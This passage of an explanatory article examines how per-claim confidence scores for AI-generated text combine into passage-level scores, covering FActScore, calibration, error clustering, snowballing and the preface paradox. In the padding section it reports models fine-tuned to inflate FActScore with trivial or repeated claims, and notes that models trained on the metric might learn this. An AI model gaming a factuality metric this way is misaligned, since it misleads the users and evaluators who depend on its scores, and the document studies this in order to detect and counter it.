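# From claim confidence to passage confidence: dependence among errors in long AI-generated text

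## Claims, confidence scores and the step from one to the other

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, often answers an open question with several paragraphs, which can contain dozens of factual statements, some of which may be false. To judge how far to trust such an answer, researchers usually split it into single statements, estimate the chance that each is true, and combine the estimates into one number for the whole text. Combining them is hard because the statements were written together about one subject, so whether one is true can affect how likely the next is to be true.

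The problem hardly arises for a short answer. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) contrast the question of who wrote the novel *1984*, which one sentence can answer, with "Who is George Orwell?", which needs a passage. They call a single score for the longer answer "both impractical and undesirable", because it hides which claims are wrong. But people still need to judge the passage as a whole. An editor must decide whether to print it, and a company must decide whether an answer needs a human check before it goes out.

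### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position t, it computes a probability p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) for every token yₜ in its vocabulary, given the user's prompt x and the tokens already written, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁. A sampling procedure then picks one token, which is added to the text before the model computes probabilities for the next position.

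A model generates each claim from the text that comes before it. Suppose the second sentence of a biography says a chemist earned her doctorate in Zurich, and the sixth describes the friends she made there. The model had the claim about the doctorate as input when it wrote the sixth sentence, whether or not she ever studied in Zurich. An early mistake can therefore lead to later ones, which researchers call snowballing. Recent models have even more earlier text to build on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that can write a long internal chain of thought before the reply, and every claim in the visible answer comes after that hidden text too.

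### Splitting the text and checking the pieces

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual procedure into three stages. A decomposition function splits the response into a set of units, a scoring function gives each unit a number from 0 to 1, and an aggregation operator combines these numbers into one, also from 0 to 1. A researcher can change any stage without changing the others.

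The usual unit is the atomic claim, a short statement that someone can check as true or false. The idea owes much to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), in which annotators broke biographies written by three AI systems into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, in fewer than 160 words. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The choice of unit can also change the overall score considerably. When Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies by the model GPT-4o, 79% of the claims passed but only 53% of the sentences, although only the claim figure excludes subjective claims.

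Today a language model normally does the splitting, and it can change the meaning. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) lists what a split must preserve when it affects the meaning, including attribution, time, quantity, negation and uncertainty. For example, "Officials said the plant was safe" is a claim about what officials said. If the splitter shortens it to "The plant was safe", a checker will grade a claim the passage never made.

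Min and colleagues had annotators compare each fact with the English Wikipedia and label it Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. "True" in this literature therefore means "supported by the chosen reference", which is close to true but not the same. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts from one system that annotators had marked Not-supported, and found that three labels were annotators' mistakes and one came from an error in Wikipedia.

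Some facts received the Irrelevant label because they depended on an earlier, unsupported fact. For example, a biography might wrongly say that its subject wrote a novel and then describe the novel. The published percentages only add up if Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so one wrong claim can lower a passage's score by several points. Part of the dependence between claims can therefore come from the labelling rules rather than from what the model knows.

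Models have largely taken over this work too. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a verifier model checks each claim against a reference answer and retrieved documents, then labels it supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only "supported" counts as true. *Position* (2026), a position paper, objects that using one language model to score another's reliability is circular, and argues for checks against outside authorities such as search engines, structured databases and theorem provers. Giving the verifier retrieved documents answers much of that objection, but it can still misread one document and mislabel several claims in the same passage in the same way.

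### Where a claim's score comes from

Labelling a claim true or false requires a reference to check it against, and a user with a new answer often has none. Claim confidence can be used instead. It is a number from 0 to 1, calculated from the model's own behaviour and meant to give the probability that a claim is true. Most methods rely on agreement across repeated samples, token probabilities or the model's stated confidence. Bakman and colleagues list another group of methods, based on the network's internal activations.

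To measure agreement, a researcher gives the model the same prompt again, perhaps ten times, and uses a second model to judge which of the new answers support the claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines the score as the number of supporting answers divided by the total number of answers. A variant excludes answers that don't mention the claim. If seven of ten answers support a claim, one contradicts it and two don't mention it, the first score is 0.70 and the variant is 7/8, or about 0.88. Both scores measure how consistently the model repeats a claim, so a false claim that it repeats consistently will also score high.

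Token probabilities require less computation, since the model has already produced them. In *LITCAB*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) find the stretch of text that a claim came from and take the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is the L-th root of the product of all L probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a product of about 0.35 and a geometric mean of 0.9. The product is the model's probability for that exact wording, which shrinks with every extra token, while the geometric mean is a typical probability per token. Neither is the probability that the claim is true, because the model can split its probability between two correct phrasings.

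Researchers obtain stated confidence by asking the model to rate a claim from 0 to 10, or by asking whether the claim is true and reading off the probability the model gives to the token "True". *Atomic Calibration* tries this with the claim alone and with the surrounding passage or the original prompt included, and notes that neighbouring claims can't influence the judgement of a claim presented alone.

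A token probability depends on everything the model had already written in the passage, including any mistakes, whereas an agreement score comes from new answers generated without access to the original text. A confidence score of 0.95 can therefore mean rather different things depending on the method.

### What a score of 0.95 ought to mean

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the claims scored 0.9 are true. The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, Liu and colleagues sort items into ten bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. If a method gives each of 1,000 claims a score of 0.95 and 850 of them are true, the error is 0.10.

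Actual methods have errors about that large or larger. *Atomic Calibration* tested several on biographies from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The plain count of supporting answers had the smallest errors, at 10 to 14 percentage points. Every other method, including the variant that ignores silent answers, had errors of 25 to 45 points. Bouchard and colleagues worked with larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and found that claim scores rarely had an error below 0.1. Errors appear smaller for whole responses. For one of the small models, the plain count had an error of 10.0 points claim by claim but only 5.6 when *Atomic Calibration* compared response-level scores with the share of true claims in each response. Probably some claims score too high and others too low, and averaging cancels some of the error.

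Even perfectly calibrated scores may be no help in telling true claims from false ones. About 79% of GPT-4o's biography claims were correct in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, so a scorer that gave every claim 0.79 would be calibrated. Calibration is also a property of a pool of claims, so it doesn't depend on how errors are distributed among passages. If 100 biographies have 20 claims each, all scored 0.95, and 100 of the 2,000 claims are false, the scores are calibrated whether each biography has one false claim or a handful of biographies have all of them.

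### One claim and its neighbour

A calibrated score for a single claim is a marginal probability, the chance that the claim is true averaged over whether the other claims are true or false. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies, each naming the subject's birthplace and school. If the birthplace is right in 90 and the school is right in 90, each claim has a marginal probability of 0.9.

Those two figures leave open how often both claims are right in the same biography. Suppose the counts come out like this:

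| | School right | School wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace right | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Birthplace wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The probability that the school is right is 87/90, or about 0.97, if the birthplace is right, but only 3/10 if the birthplace is wrong. The two claims are statistically dependent, which means that learning whether one is true changes the probability that the other is true. If they were independent, the school would be right 90% of the time in either case, and both claims would be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the biographies, rather than the 87% seen here.

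The rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) always holds, and here it gives 0.9 × 0.967 = 0.87. Multiplying the two marginals replaces P(B given A) with P(B), which is safe only if A and B are independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with systems that work only if every component works, shows that for two components the resulting error is exactly their covariance, a standard measure of how far two quantities move together. In the table, the covariance is 0.06. The product is too high when one claim being true makes the other less likely, as when a biography gives two different years for one event and at most one can be right.

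### Twenty claims at 0.95

Suppose a splitter finds 20 atomic claims in a biography, and a scorer gives each one a confidence of 0.95. Suppose also that the scores are calibrated, although the methods above do not achieve this. How far can a reader trust the biography as a whole?

One answer is 0.95, the plain average of the twenty identical claim scores. Bouchard and colleagues use this average as their main rule for turning claim scores into a response score. *AGSC* (2026) groups the units of a response by theme and gives the dominant themes more weight, but any weighted average of these scores is still 0.95. The minimum and the geometric mean, which Bouchard and colleagues try as alternatives, also give 0.95.

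Multiplying the biography's twenty scores of 0.95, instead of averaging them, gives about 0.36, which is the probability that every claim is correct if the errors are independent. With 40 such claims, the average would stay at 0.95 but the product would fall to 0.13. A reader will probably rely on the text if told 0.95, but probably not if told 0.36.

In *Introducing GPT-5.2*, OpenAI explains that its error rates per claim are far lower than its error rates per response because most responses contain many claims. Its earlier figures for GPT-5, from real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, are close to the running example. OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the claims by the model's "thinking" version were incorrect, with 7.2 correct claims per response, or about seven and a half claims in all. If errors were independent, roughly 29% of responses of that length would contain at least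 one. OpenAI's figure was 4.8%, but it counted only responses with a major error, while the 4.5% covered incorrect claims of any size. Responses also vary in length. Some of the gap between 29% and 4.8% may come from errors that cluster in a few bad responses, but the published numbers don't show how much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) instead reports the share of responses with any factual error.

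## What a passage-level score could measure

The average, 0.95, estimates how much of the biography is true, and the product, 0.36, estimates the chance that all of it is true. A reader might want to know something else, such as whether the main point is right. So it helps to decide what the combined score should measure before choosing how to combine the claim scores.

### Five targets

Suppose a passage has n claims. Let Xᵢ be 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false, and let pᵢ be the chance that Xᵢ is 1, which a calibrated claim confidence gives. Let E be the number of false claims. To illustrate the targets, the last column below gives their values for the biography with twenty claims at 0.95, treating the errors as independent.

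| Target | Formula | Value for the biography |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fraction correct | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.95 |
| All-correct probability | P(E = 0) | 0.36 |
| Chance of at most k errors | P(E ≤ k) | 0.74 for k = 1, 0.92 for k = 2 |
| Importance-weighted fraction | (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) | 0.95 |
| Truth of the passage as a whole | P(T = 1) | at most 0.36 |

Here wᵢ is a weight for how much claim i matters. T is 1 if every claim is true and the passage connects the claims correctly, for example in who did what, in what order and why. If the splitter has kept each claim's meaning, T is 1 only if E is 0, so the last target is never higher than the all-correct probability.

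The expected fraction correct is useful for comparing models. Min and colleagues' FActScore is the same fraction, calculated after someone has checked the claims. A researcher comparing two models averages it over hundreds of passages, and for that purpose it matters little whether the errors are spread out or bunched in a few. Dependence among errors doesn't affect either expected fraction, but it can greatly change the other three targets.

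A lawyer who signs a legal filing is responsible for every citation in it. Nineteen real cases don't make up for an invented one, so the score should measure the all-correct probability. A filing with an all-correct probability of 0.36 needs checking, however high its average confidence per citation.

An editor can accept a few errors in a draft if the checker has time to fix them. If the checker can fix two errors and drafts with more go back to the writer, the editor needs to know the probability that a draft has at most two. If that probability is 0.92 for the biography, it is probably worth checking, but 0.92 would be too low for a legal filing.

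In a dosage instruction, some errors matter more than others. A leaflet about a painkiller might contain twenty claims, three of which are the dose, the interval and the daily maximum. Giving these three more weight helps, but a weighted fraction still lets correct background make up for a wrong dose. Even if only these three counted, and counted equally, a leaflet with only the dose wrong would score two thirds. A better target is the probability that all three are right, which is the all-correct probability restricted to the claims that matter. The weighted fraction is the right choice when errors do harm in proportion to their importance and the harms add up, as when a teacher grades an essay.

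For an account of a living person, or of how an event came about, the score should measure whether the passage as a whole is true. Readers come away with an overall impression of the person or event, and a set of true statements can still leave them with a false one.

### Two errors here, two errors there

Suppose two answers each contain twenty claims, two of them false. The first answer gets two background details wrong, while the second gets its central claim and one detail wrong. Any target that depends only on the number of errors has the same value for both answers, whether it is the fraction correct (0.90), having no errors (false), or having at most two errors (true). If the central claim has a weight of 10 and every other claim a weight of 1, the weighted fraction correct is 27/29, or 0.93, for the first answer and 18/29, or 0.62, for the second.

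Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much this matters in practice. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries from six datasets, each in a paragraph. The model then made two altered versions of every answer, one with the most important information removed and one with it falsified. For example, when the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the falsified answer opens by calling him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. The rest of the paragraph stays the same, including a later mention of the Apache.

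For questions with a single right answer, falsifying the key information lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. The drop was small mainly because these answers had about 22 claims each, so one extra false claim can lower the score by only four or five points. Checker errors were not the main reason. Wanner and colleagues then had a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and scored only the vital ones. This score fell from 72.8% to 48.7% after the falsification. The share of answers with at least one vital claim wrong, which corresponds to the restricted target for the dosage leaflet, rose from 45% to 90%.

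The 45% is a problem because those answers were unaltered. Either GPT-4o often got something vital wrong or the labelling and checking are noisy, and a user of this score would have to look at nearly half of the ordinary answers. Errors also probably cluster in some answers. The unaltered answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a biography, had about 11 vital claims each, and 83% of vital claims passed. If errors were independent, nearly nine in ten answers would have a vital error at that rate, but only 53% did. Differences in how many vital claims the answers contain may also explain part of that gap.

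There is no agreed way to choose the weights. In a biography, it isn't obvious whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace. The labelling model marked 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open-ended answer as vital. Wanner and colleagues leave the choice of weights open. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives more weight to claims that more of them mention. This avoids relying on anyone's opinion, but it measures what models usually include, which might not be what a particular user needs.

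Removing the key information had no effect on FActScore, which was 82.8% for the shortened answers. All five targets share this limitation because they concern the claims a passage contains. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) addresses omissions by building a separate list of facts from retrieved documents. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the query and for how central it is to the topic, and the fact's importance is a weighted sum of the two ratings. The score is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list. This score requires outside documents, so claim confidence can't replace it.

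### Padding and repetition

A model can also raise the fraction of its claims that are correct by adding trivial ones, without knowing anything more about the subject. If 14 of a passage's 20 claims are true, the fraction is 70%. Adding twenty trivially true statements, such as "she was a person", raises it to 34 out of 40, or 85%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that a model can learn to raise its FActScore by adding obvious or repeated claims. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write biographies full of obvious statements, and another to repeat easy facts in different words. The ordinary model's biographies had a FActScore of 54%, compared with 83% for the obvious ones and 78% for the repetitive ones. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 82% with obvious statements but only 35% with repetition, perhaps because a model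 has to produce at least one correct fact before it can repeat it. In another test, they falsified about half of the supported claims in good biographies and then added filler. With enough filler, the damaged versions scored higher than the originals. Some researchers train models to score well on FActScore, so models could learn to pad their text this way without anyone intending it.

Their remedy, Core, selects claims before anyone verifies them. It starts from a list H of statements that are true of nearly every subject, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim c a weight of

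w(c) = −log P(c | H).

A claim that follows from the list has a probability near 1 and so a weight near 0. Core picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. A further rule guards against claims that the splitter made up. With Core, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, close to their original 54%, while the obvious ones fell to 36.2% and the repetitive ones to 21.9%. The method depends on a model's judgement of which claims imply others, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it stops every trick.

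Padding a passage with trivially true claims adds no errors, so it does not change the all-correct probability or the chance of at most k errors. Repetition is harder to handle. Suppose a passage makes one claim in ten wordings, each with a confidence of 0.9. The ten statements are all true or all false, so the all-correct probability is 0.9, but multiplying the scores gives 0.35. If the claim is false, the error count rises by ten for what an editor would call one mistake. Anyone counting errors should therefore remove repeats first.

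### Claims that are each true of somebody

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a biography generated by Llama-13b-chat of a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer called Dick Hanley, and the date of death to another Dick Hanley, who was in American football. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph for one man or the other, so the biography's FActScore is 100% even though the person it describes never existed.

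To find out how often models do this, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people who share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. For each name, a search system retrieved the five best-matching Wikipedia passages, each about 100 words long. Together, these passages often covered several of the namesakes. A model then wrote a biography using only those passages. Each passage came with its Wikipedia title, and some titles included a label such as "(Swimmer)", so the model usually had some clue about which person a passage described.

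Their revised score, D-FActScore, adds two steps. An annotator first sorts the claims into groups, putting two claims together if a reader with no other knowledge would think they were about the same individual. The annotator then finds the one Wikipedia page that best fits each group. The formula is still a fraction,

D-FActScore = (1/n) × (s₁ + … + sₙ),

but sᵢ is 1 only if the page for claim i's group supports claim i. In ordinary FActScore, support from any page will do. So whether "Hanley died in 1970" counts as true depends on which Hanley the rest of the paragraph is about, which makes this a case of evaluative dependence.

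Three annotators scored 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Individuals a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography, and they explain most of the result. ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made it clear that there were two. Llama drew on as many people as Tulu but almost always presented them as one. The revised score also reverses the order of the two open models. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama often copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which makes individual claims accurate but doesn't help readers tell the people apart.

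An automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 does the sorting, ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but its scores were too high. It gave Llama 86.4, compared with the annotators' 78.4. On all 500 names, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored barely higher than the one with 13 billion.

These numbers come from 2023 models tested on names chosen to cause errors, so they don't measure how often current models merge people in ordinary use, though it still happens. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that Google's AI summary blended the Canadian musician's biography with that of another man with the same last name and falsely described MacIsaac as a sex offender. A First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert and later apologised.

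D-FActScore also still measures how much of a passage is right. One biography in the study combines the lives of three men called John Hemming and scores 71%, because most of its claims fit the best-matching man. The biography is false as a description of one person, so a score for the truth of the whole passage would be 0.

A better splitter could fix some of these cases. If the splitter had written "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970", an ordinary checker would have marked the claim false. But the splitter would have to select which details to carry over into which claims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees a split into atomic claims preserves truth.

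Other links between claims can fail too. Chiang and Lee give the example "Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain." Both facts are true, but the "because" is false. D-FActScore doesn't cover this kind of error. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested the order of events. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model split each into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a smooth story in the new order. A shuffled story can make a man's violence look like a response to his partner's outing with someone else, when the violence came first.

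The test was whether a score ranked the honest summary above the reshuffled one. FActScore did this 50.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The best existing evaluator, GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text at once, reached only 64%. Zheng and colleagues built a score that checks the order of events as well as the events themselves, and it beat the earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 points. Even a perfect check of this kind would miss some misleading passages because, as *SoK* points out, readers infer more from a text than its statements support.

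### The preface paradox

Philosophers have known since the 1960s that someone can be confident in every statement in a text without being confident in the whole. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, starts from a mathematics textbook in which Raymond Wilder thanks his colleagues and takes the blame for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". Wilder presumably believed each statement in the book, since he kept it in, but he also believed that some of them were wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* notes that a reprint thirty years later contained three pages of corrections.

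Call the statements in such a book s₁ to sₙ. The paradox needs four premises:

1. The author rationally believes each of s₁, …, sₙ, having checked them all.
2. The author rationally believes that at least one of them is false, because readers found errors in earlier books.
3. If it is rational to believe p and rational to believe q, it is rational to believe "p and q".
4. It is never rational to believe something and also believe its negation.

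The author rationally believes each statement, so repeated use of the third premise, which philosophers call agglomeration or conjunction closure, implies that the author rationally believes they are all true. By the second premise, the author also rationally believes that they are not all true. The fourth premise rules out rationally holding both beliefs, so at least one premise must be false.

Makinson's own tentative reply is that "rational" can describe a single belief or a whole set of beliefs. Each of the author's beliefs is rational, including the one in the preface, but the set is not. He admits that this is unwelcome, because the author must then change some beliefs to make the set rational, and it is hard to see which. In a later paper, *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, he accepts that a person can rationally hold inconsistent beliefs, and keeps conjunction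 only as a "lossy" rule.

The most common reply is to reject the third premise. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, explains the appeal of this reply by noting that twelve independent claims at 0.9 each have a probability of about 0.28 of all being true, so someone who follows the premise can end up believing something that is much more likely to be false. The philosopher Henry Kyburg rejected the premise in 1961 because of lotteries. If a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.99 for every ticket, yet the 100 statements can't all be true. The lottery is also an extreme case of dependence. Multiplying the probabilities as if the statements were independent gives 0.37, but the probability that they are all true is zero.

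Critics of this reply ask why inconsistency should be acceptable here when it is a reason to change one's mind everywhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, on Kyburg's behalf, that inconsistency is tolerable when it is spread over a very large number of beliefs but becomes a problem when it is confined to a few. Lissia and Sprenger prefer to restrict the premise rather than drop it, modeling their approach on how logicians treat conflicting obligations.

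One can also deny the first premise by saying that belief requires complete certainty. An author who is only 99.9% sure of a statement then doesn't believe it, which removes the conflict, but it also means that people don't believe most of what they ordinarily say they believe. Silva also mentions a proposal by Hannes Leitgeb to keep closure, consistency and probabilities together by changing the conditions under which high confidence amounts to belief.

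A passage-level score doesn't require settling this. The paradox concerns all-or-nothing belief, and the contradiction disappears when the author reports probabilities instead. Confidence of 0.999 in each of 1,000 independent statements is consistent with confidence of 0.37 that all of them are true. The paradox does rule out a rule such as "trust the passage if every claim in it passes 0.95", at least if "trust the passage" means expecting no errors. A request for a single "confidence in the passage" is ambiguous in the same way, since the author could honestly answer 0.999 or 0.37.

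The author expects errors because readers found them in earlier books, and can expect them without adding up doubts about the individual statements. Similarly, a publisher who knows that 45 of an author's last 50 books needed corrections can estimate the probability that the next one is entirely correct at about 0.1, without a confidence score for any sentence in it.

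## Why errors in one passage come in clusters

Errors in AI-generated text tend to cluster, so one biography may have none and the next may have nine. A publisher's record of past corrections already reflects any clustering of errors within books. Confidence scores for single claims don't show how errors occur together, so anyone who combines them needs to know how errors are distributed across passages. The causes of clustering matter because a remedy for one may not fix another, and because confidence scores may reflect some causes and miss others.

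### Ignorance, snowballing and logic

Errors in a passage often share a cause. Suppose a user asks for a biography of a violinist whose name appears only a few times in the model's training text. The model will probably still supply a birthplace, a teacher and an orchestra, but it will be guessing all three. The guesses are all likely to be wrong because the model had so little information about the violinist, not because one error causes another. Even if the model guessed the birthplace correctly, it would still be guessing the teacher.

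Errors snowball when the model builds on a mistake it has already written. Suppose the model has seen plenty of text about the violinist but, through an unlucky draw of tokens, calls her a painter in the first sentence. It then invents exhibitions and galleries to match. If the first sentence had said "violinist", the later ones might have been correct. An error counts as snowballed only if it would have been less likely without the earlier one, so two errors side by side are not enough to show snowballing.

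Logic also links claims, regardless of what the model knows. "She was born in Zurich" entails "she was born in Switzerland". If the first claim has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.9, the chance that both are true is 0.7. Multiplying the two probabilities, which assumes the claims are independent, gives 0.63. Claims can also exclude each other, as two different birth years for the same person do, and then the chance that both are true is zero.

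These links affect confidence scores differently. An agreement score will probably be low for every claim about an obscure violinist, so it can reflect shared ignorance, but it doesn't account for this passage's mistake about her profession. A token probability does, but the mistake may raise the score of a further false claim, because a gallery is a likely thing to mention once the text has called her a painter. Residual dependence is the dependence that remains among the claims after accounting for their scores, and it is the part that can mislead someone who multiplies good scores together.

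### Two meanings of "independent"

Papers on this subject use "independent" in two senses. It can mean that claims are statistically independent, so the probability that they are all correct can be found by multiplying their individual probabilities. It can also mean that a checker can judge each claim without looking at the others.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) address the evaluative sense in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. They say an answer has "independent factuality" if each claim is true when judged alone, and "coherent factuality" if a reader can deduce each claim from the claims before it, the question and an agreed body of knowledge. In one of their examples, a model solves an algebra problem about points on a straight line. It writes that the slope is −3/2, that the slope is also −9/(p − 2), and that setting these equal gives an equation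 for p. An earlier filtering method deletes the second step because of its low confidence and keeps the third. Every remaining step is true, but "setting these equal" now refers to an expression that has been deleted. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives a shorter example from the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, where "p² is even" is valid only if "p² = 2q²" is kept.

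Rubin-Toles and colleagues consider independent factuality appropriate for "pure recall tasks, like biography generation". That is reasonable for evaluation, since a checker can look up a person's birthplace without knowing which school they attended. But errors about the two facts can still be statistically dependent, and for an obscure person they probably are.

If a checker counts a step as correct only when everything it relies on is also correct, one early mistake makes every step built on it count as incorrect. The labels are then statistically dependent by definition.

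### Answering first and explaining afterwards

The term "snowballing" comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wanted to know whether models state falsehoods only when they lack knowledge, or also to stay consistent with something they have already written. They built three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- **Prime numbers.** Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The answer is always yes.
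- **Senators.** Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The answer is always no.
- **Flights.** Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one city to another? The answer is always no.

Supporting a wrong answer to any of these questions requires a false fact about, for example, a factorisation, a senator or a flight. The questions are also hard to answer immediately. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, does a limited amount of computation per token, and Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting this isn't enough to answer the prime-number and flight questions in general.

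GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.4% of the time. Their average accuracy was 16.6% and 39.9% respectively, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745.

Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. For example, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677 when asked separately. The flight questions are especially informative because the prompt included the full list of flights, so a model that invented a flight had been given the correct information.

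One weakness of this test is that every claim the models had to check was false, so a model that tends to answer "no" would do well without recognising anything. A second experiment also supports the snowballing account. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", which put the reasoning before the answer, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. This suggests that committing to an answer early caused many of the errors, although reasoning first also gives the model more tokens in which to compute. Some snowballing remained, since about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that the model rejected when asked separately. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choices more random, hardly helped.

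Zhang and colleagues chose these questions to bring the problem out. They suspected that it also occurs in open-ended writing but didn't test that.

### One false claim after another

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looks for it in ordinary factual answers. The study uses eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models responded to requests for biographies of 64 people, 401 LongFact++ prompts on a wide range of topics, and questions about 48 subjects that real users had raised with chatbots. All the models answered straight away, without extended reasoning.

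Anthropic's model Claude split the answers into claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported after searching the web. For the 48 subjects from real users, it checked the claims against a fixed collection of web pages instead of searching. No person checked a sample of the labels.

The main measurement, taken on answers to the LongFact++ prompts, is how often a claim is false immediately after a false claim and how often immediately after a true one. The table gives both rates for four Qwen3 models. "Mixed" answers contain at least one true and one false claim.

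| Model | All answers: false after true | False after false | Ratio | Mixed answers: false after true | False after false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 95% | 1.28 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44% | 84% | 1.93 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 75% | 2.25 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 65% | 2.85 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Each ratio is based on thousands of pairs, and every 95% confidence interval lies above 1. The mixed-answer ratio also stayed above 1 at lower sampling temperatures. The errors therefore cluster strongly. An 8-billion-parameter model is nearly three times as likely to write a false claim after a false claim as after a true one.

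Chakrabarti also concludes that snowballing gets worse as models grow, but the rising ratio is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The smallest model writes a false claim after 74% of its true ones, so its ratio can't exceed 1/0.74, or 1.35, however strong the clustering is. Odds have no such ceiling. Across all answers, the odds of a false claim are roughly six to seven times as high after a false claim as after a true one for all four models. In mixed answers, they are about 1.4 times as high for the smallest model and between 2.3 and 2.5 times as high for the other three. By this measure, clustering barely changes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

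### How much could difficulty explain?

Differences in topic difficulty can produce clusters like these on their own. Suppose a model writes answers of ten claims each, half on easy topics and half on hard ones. Each claim has a 10% chance of being false on an easy topic and a 70% chance on a hard one, and no claim affects any other. Across all the answers, a claim is false 62.5% of the time after a false claim and 25% of the time after a true one, a ratio of 2.5. The rates differ because a false claim is more likely to be on a hard topic, where the next claim is also more likely to be false. Qwen3-8B's rates were similar, at 65% and 23%.

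Chakrabarti deals with this problem by restricting the comparison to mixed answers, on the grounds that the model must know at least something about the topic. If all claims were independent and equally likely to be false, the restriction would push the ratio below 1, because it excludes answers whose claims are all false or all true. With five claims at 50% each, for example, a false claim would follow 47% of false claims and 53% of true ones. A ratio of 1.71 in mixed answers is therefore evidence of dependence.

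But keeping only mixed answers doesn't equalise difficulty, because a mixed answer can have one false claim in ten or nine in ten. In the invented example, this restriction gives rates of about 61% and 35%, a ratio of 1.7. The example has two levels of difficulty and no snowballing, yet it comes close to both of the ratios for Qwen3-8B. Snowballing may still occur in the real answers, but these ratios can't establish it.

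Other shared causes could raise the ratios. A model may have plenty of information about someone's career but little about their childhood, so errors would cluster in the part of the answer about childhood. A splitter can turn one false sentence into several neighbouring false claims, and a verifier that misreads one web page can have the same effect.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*) measured how errors are related within a passage after removing differences between passages. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and marked each claim 0 if it was supported and 1 if it wasn't. They then subtracted each biography's average error rate from its marks and calculated how strongly an error at one position is associated with an error k positions later. This autocorrelation is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the errors match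 perfectly.

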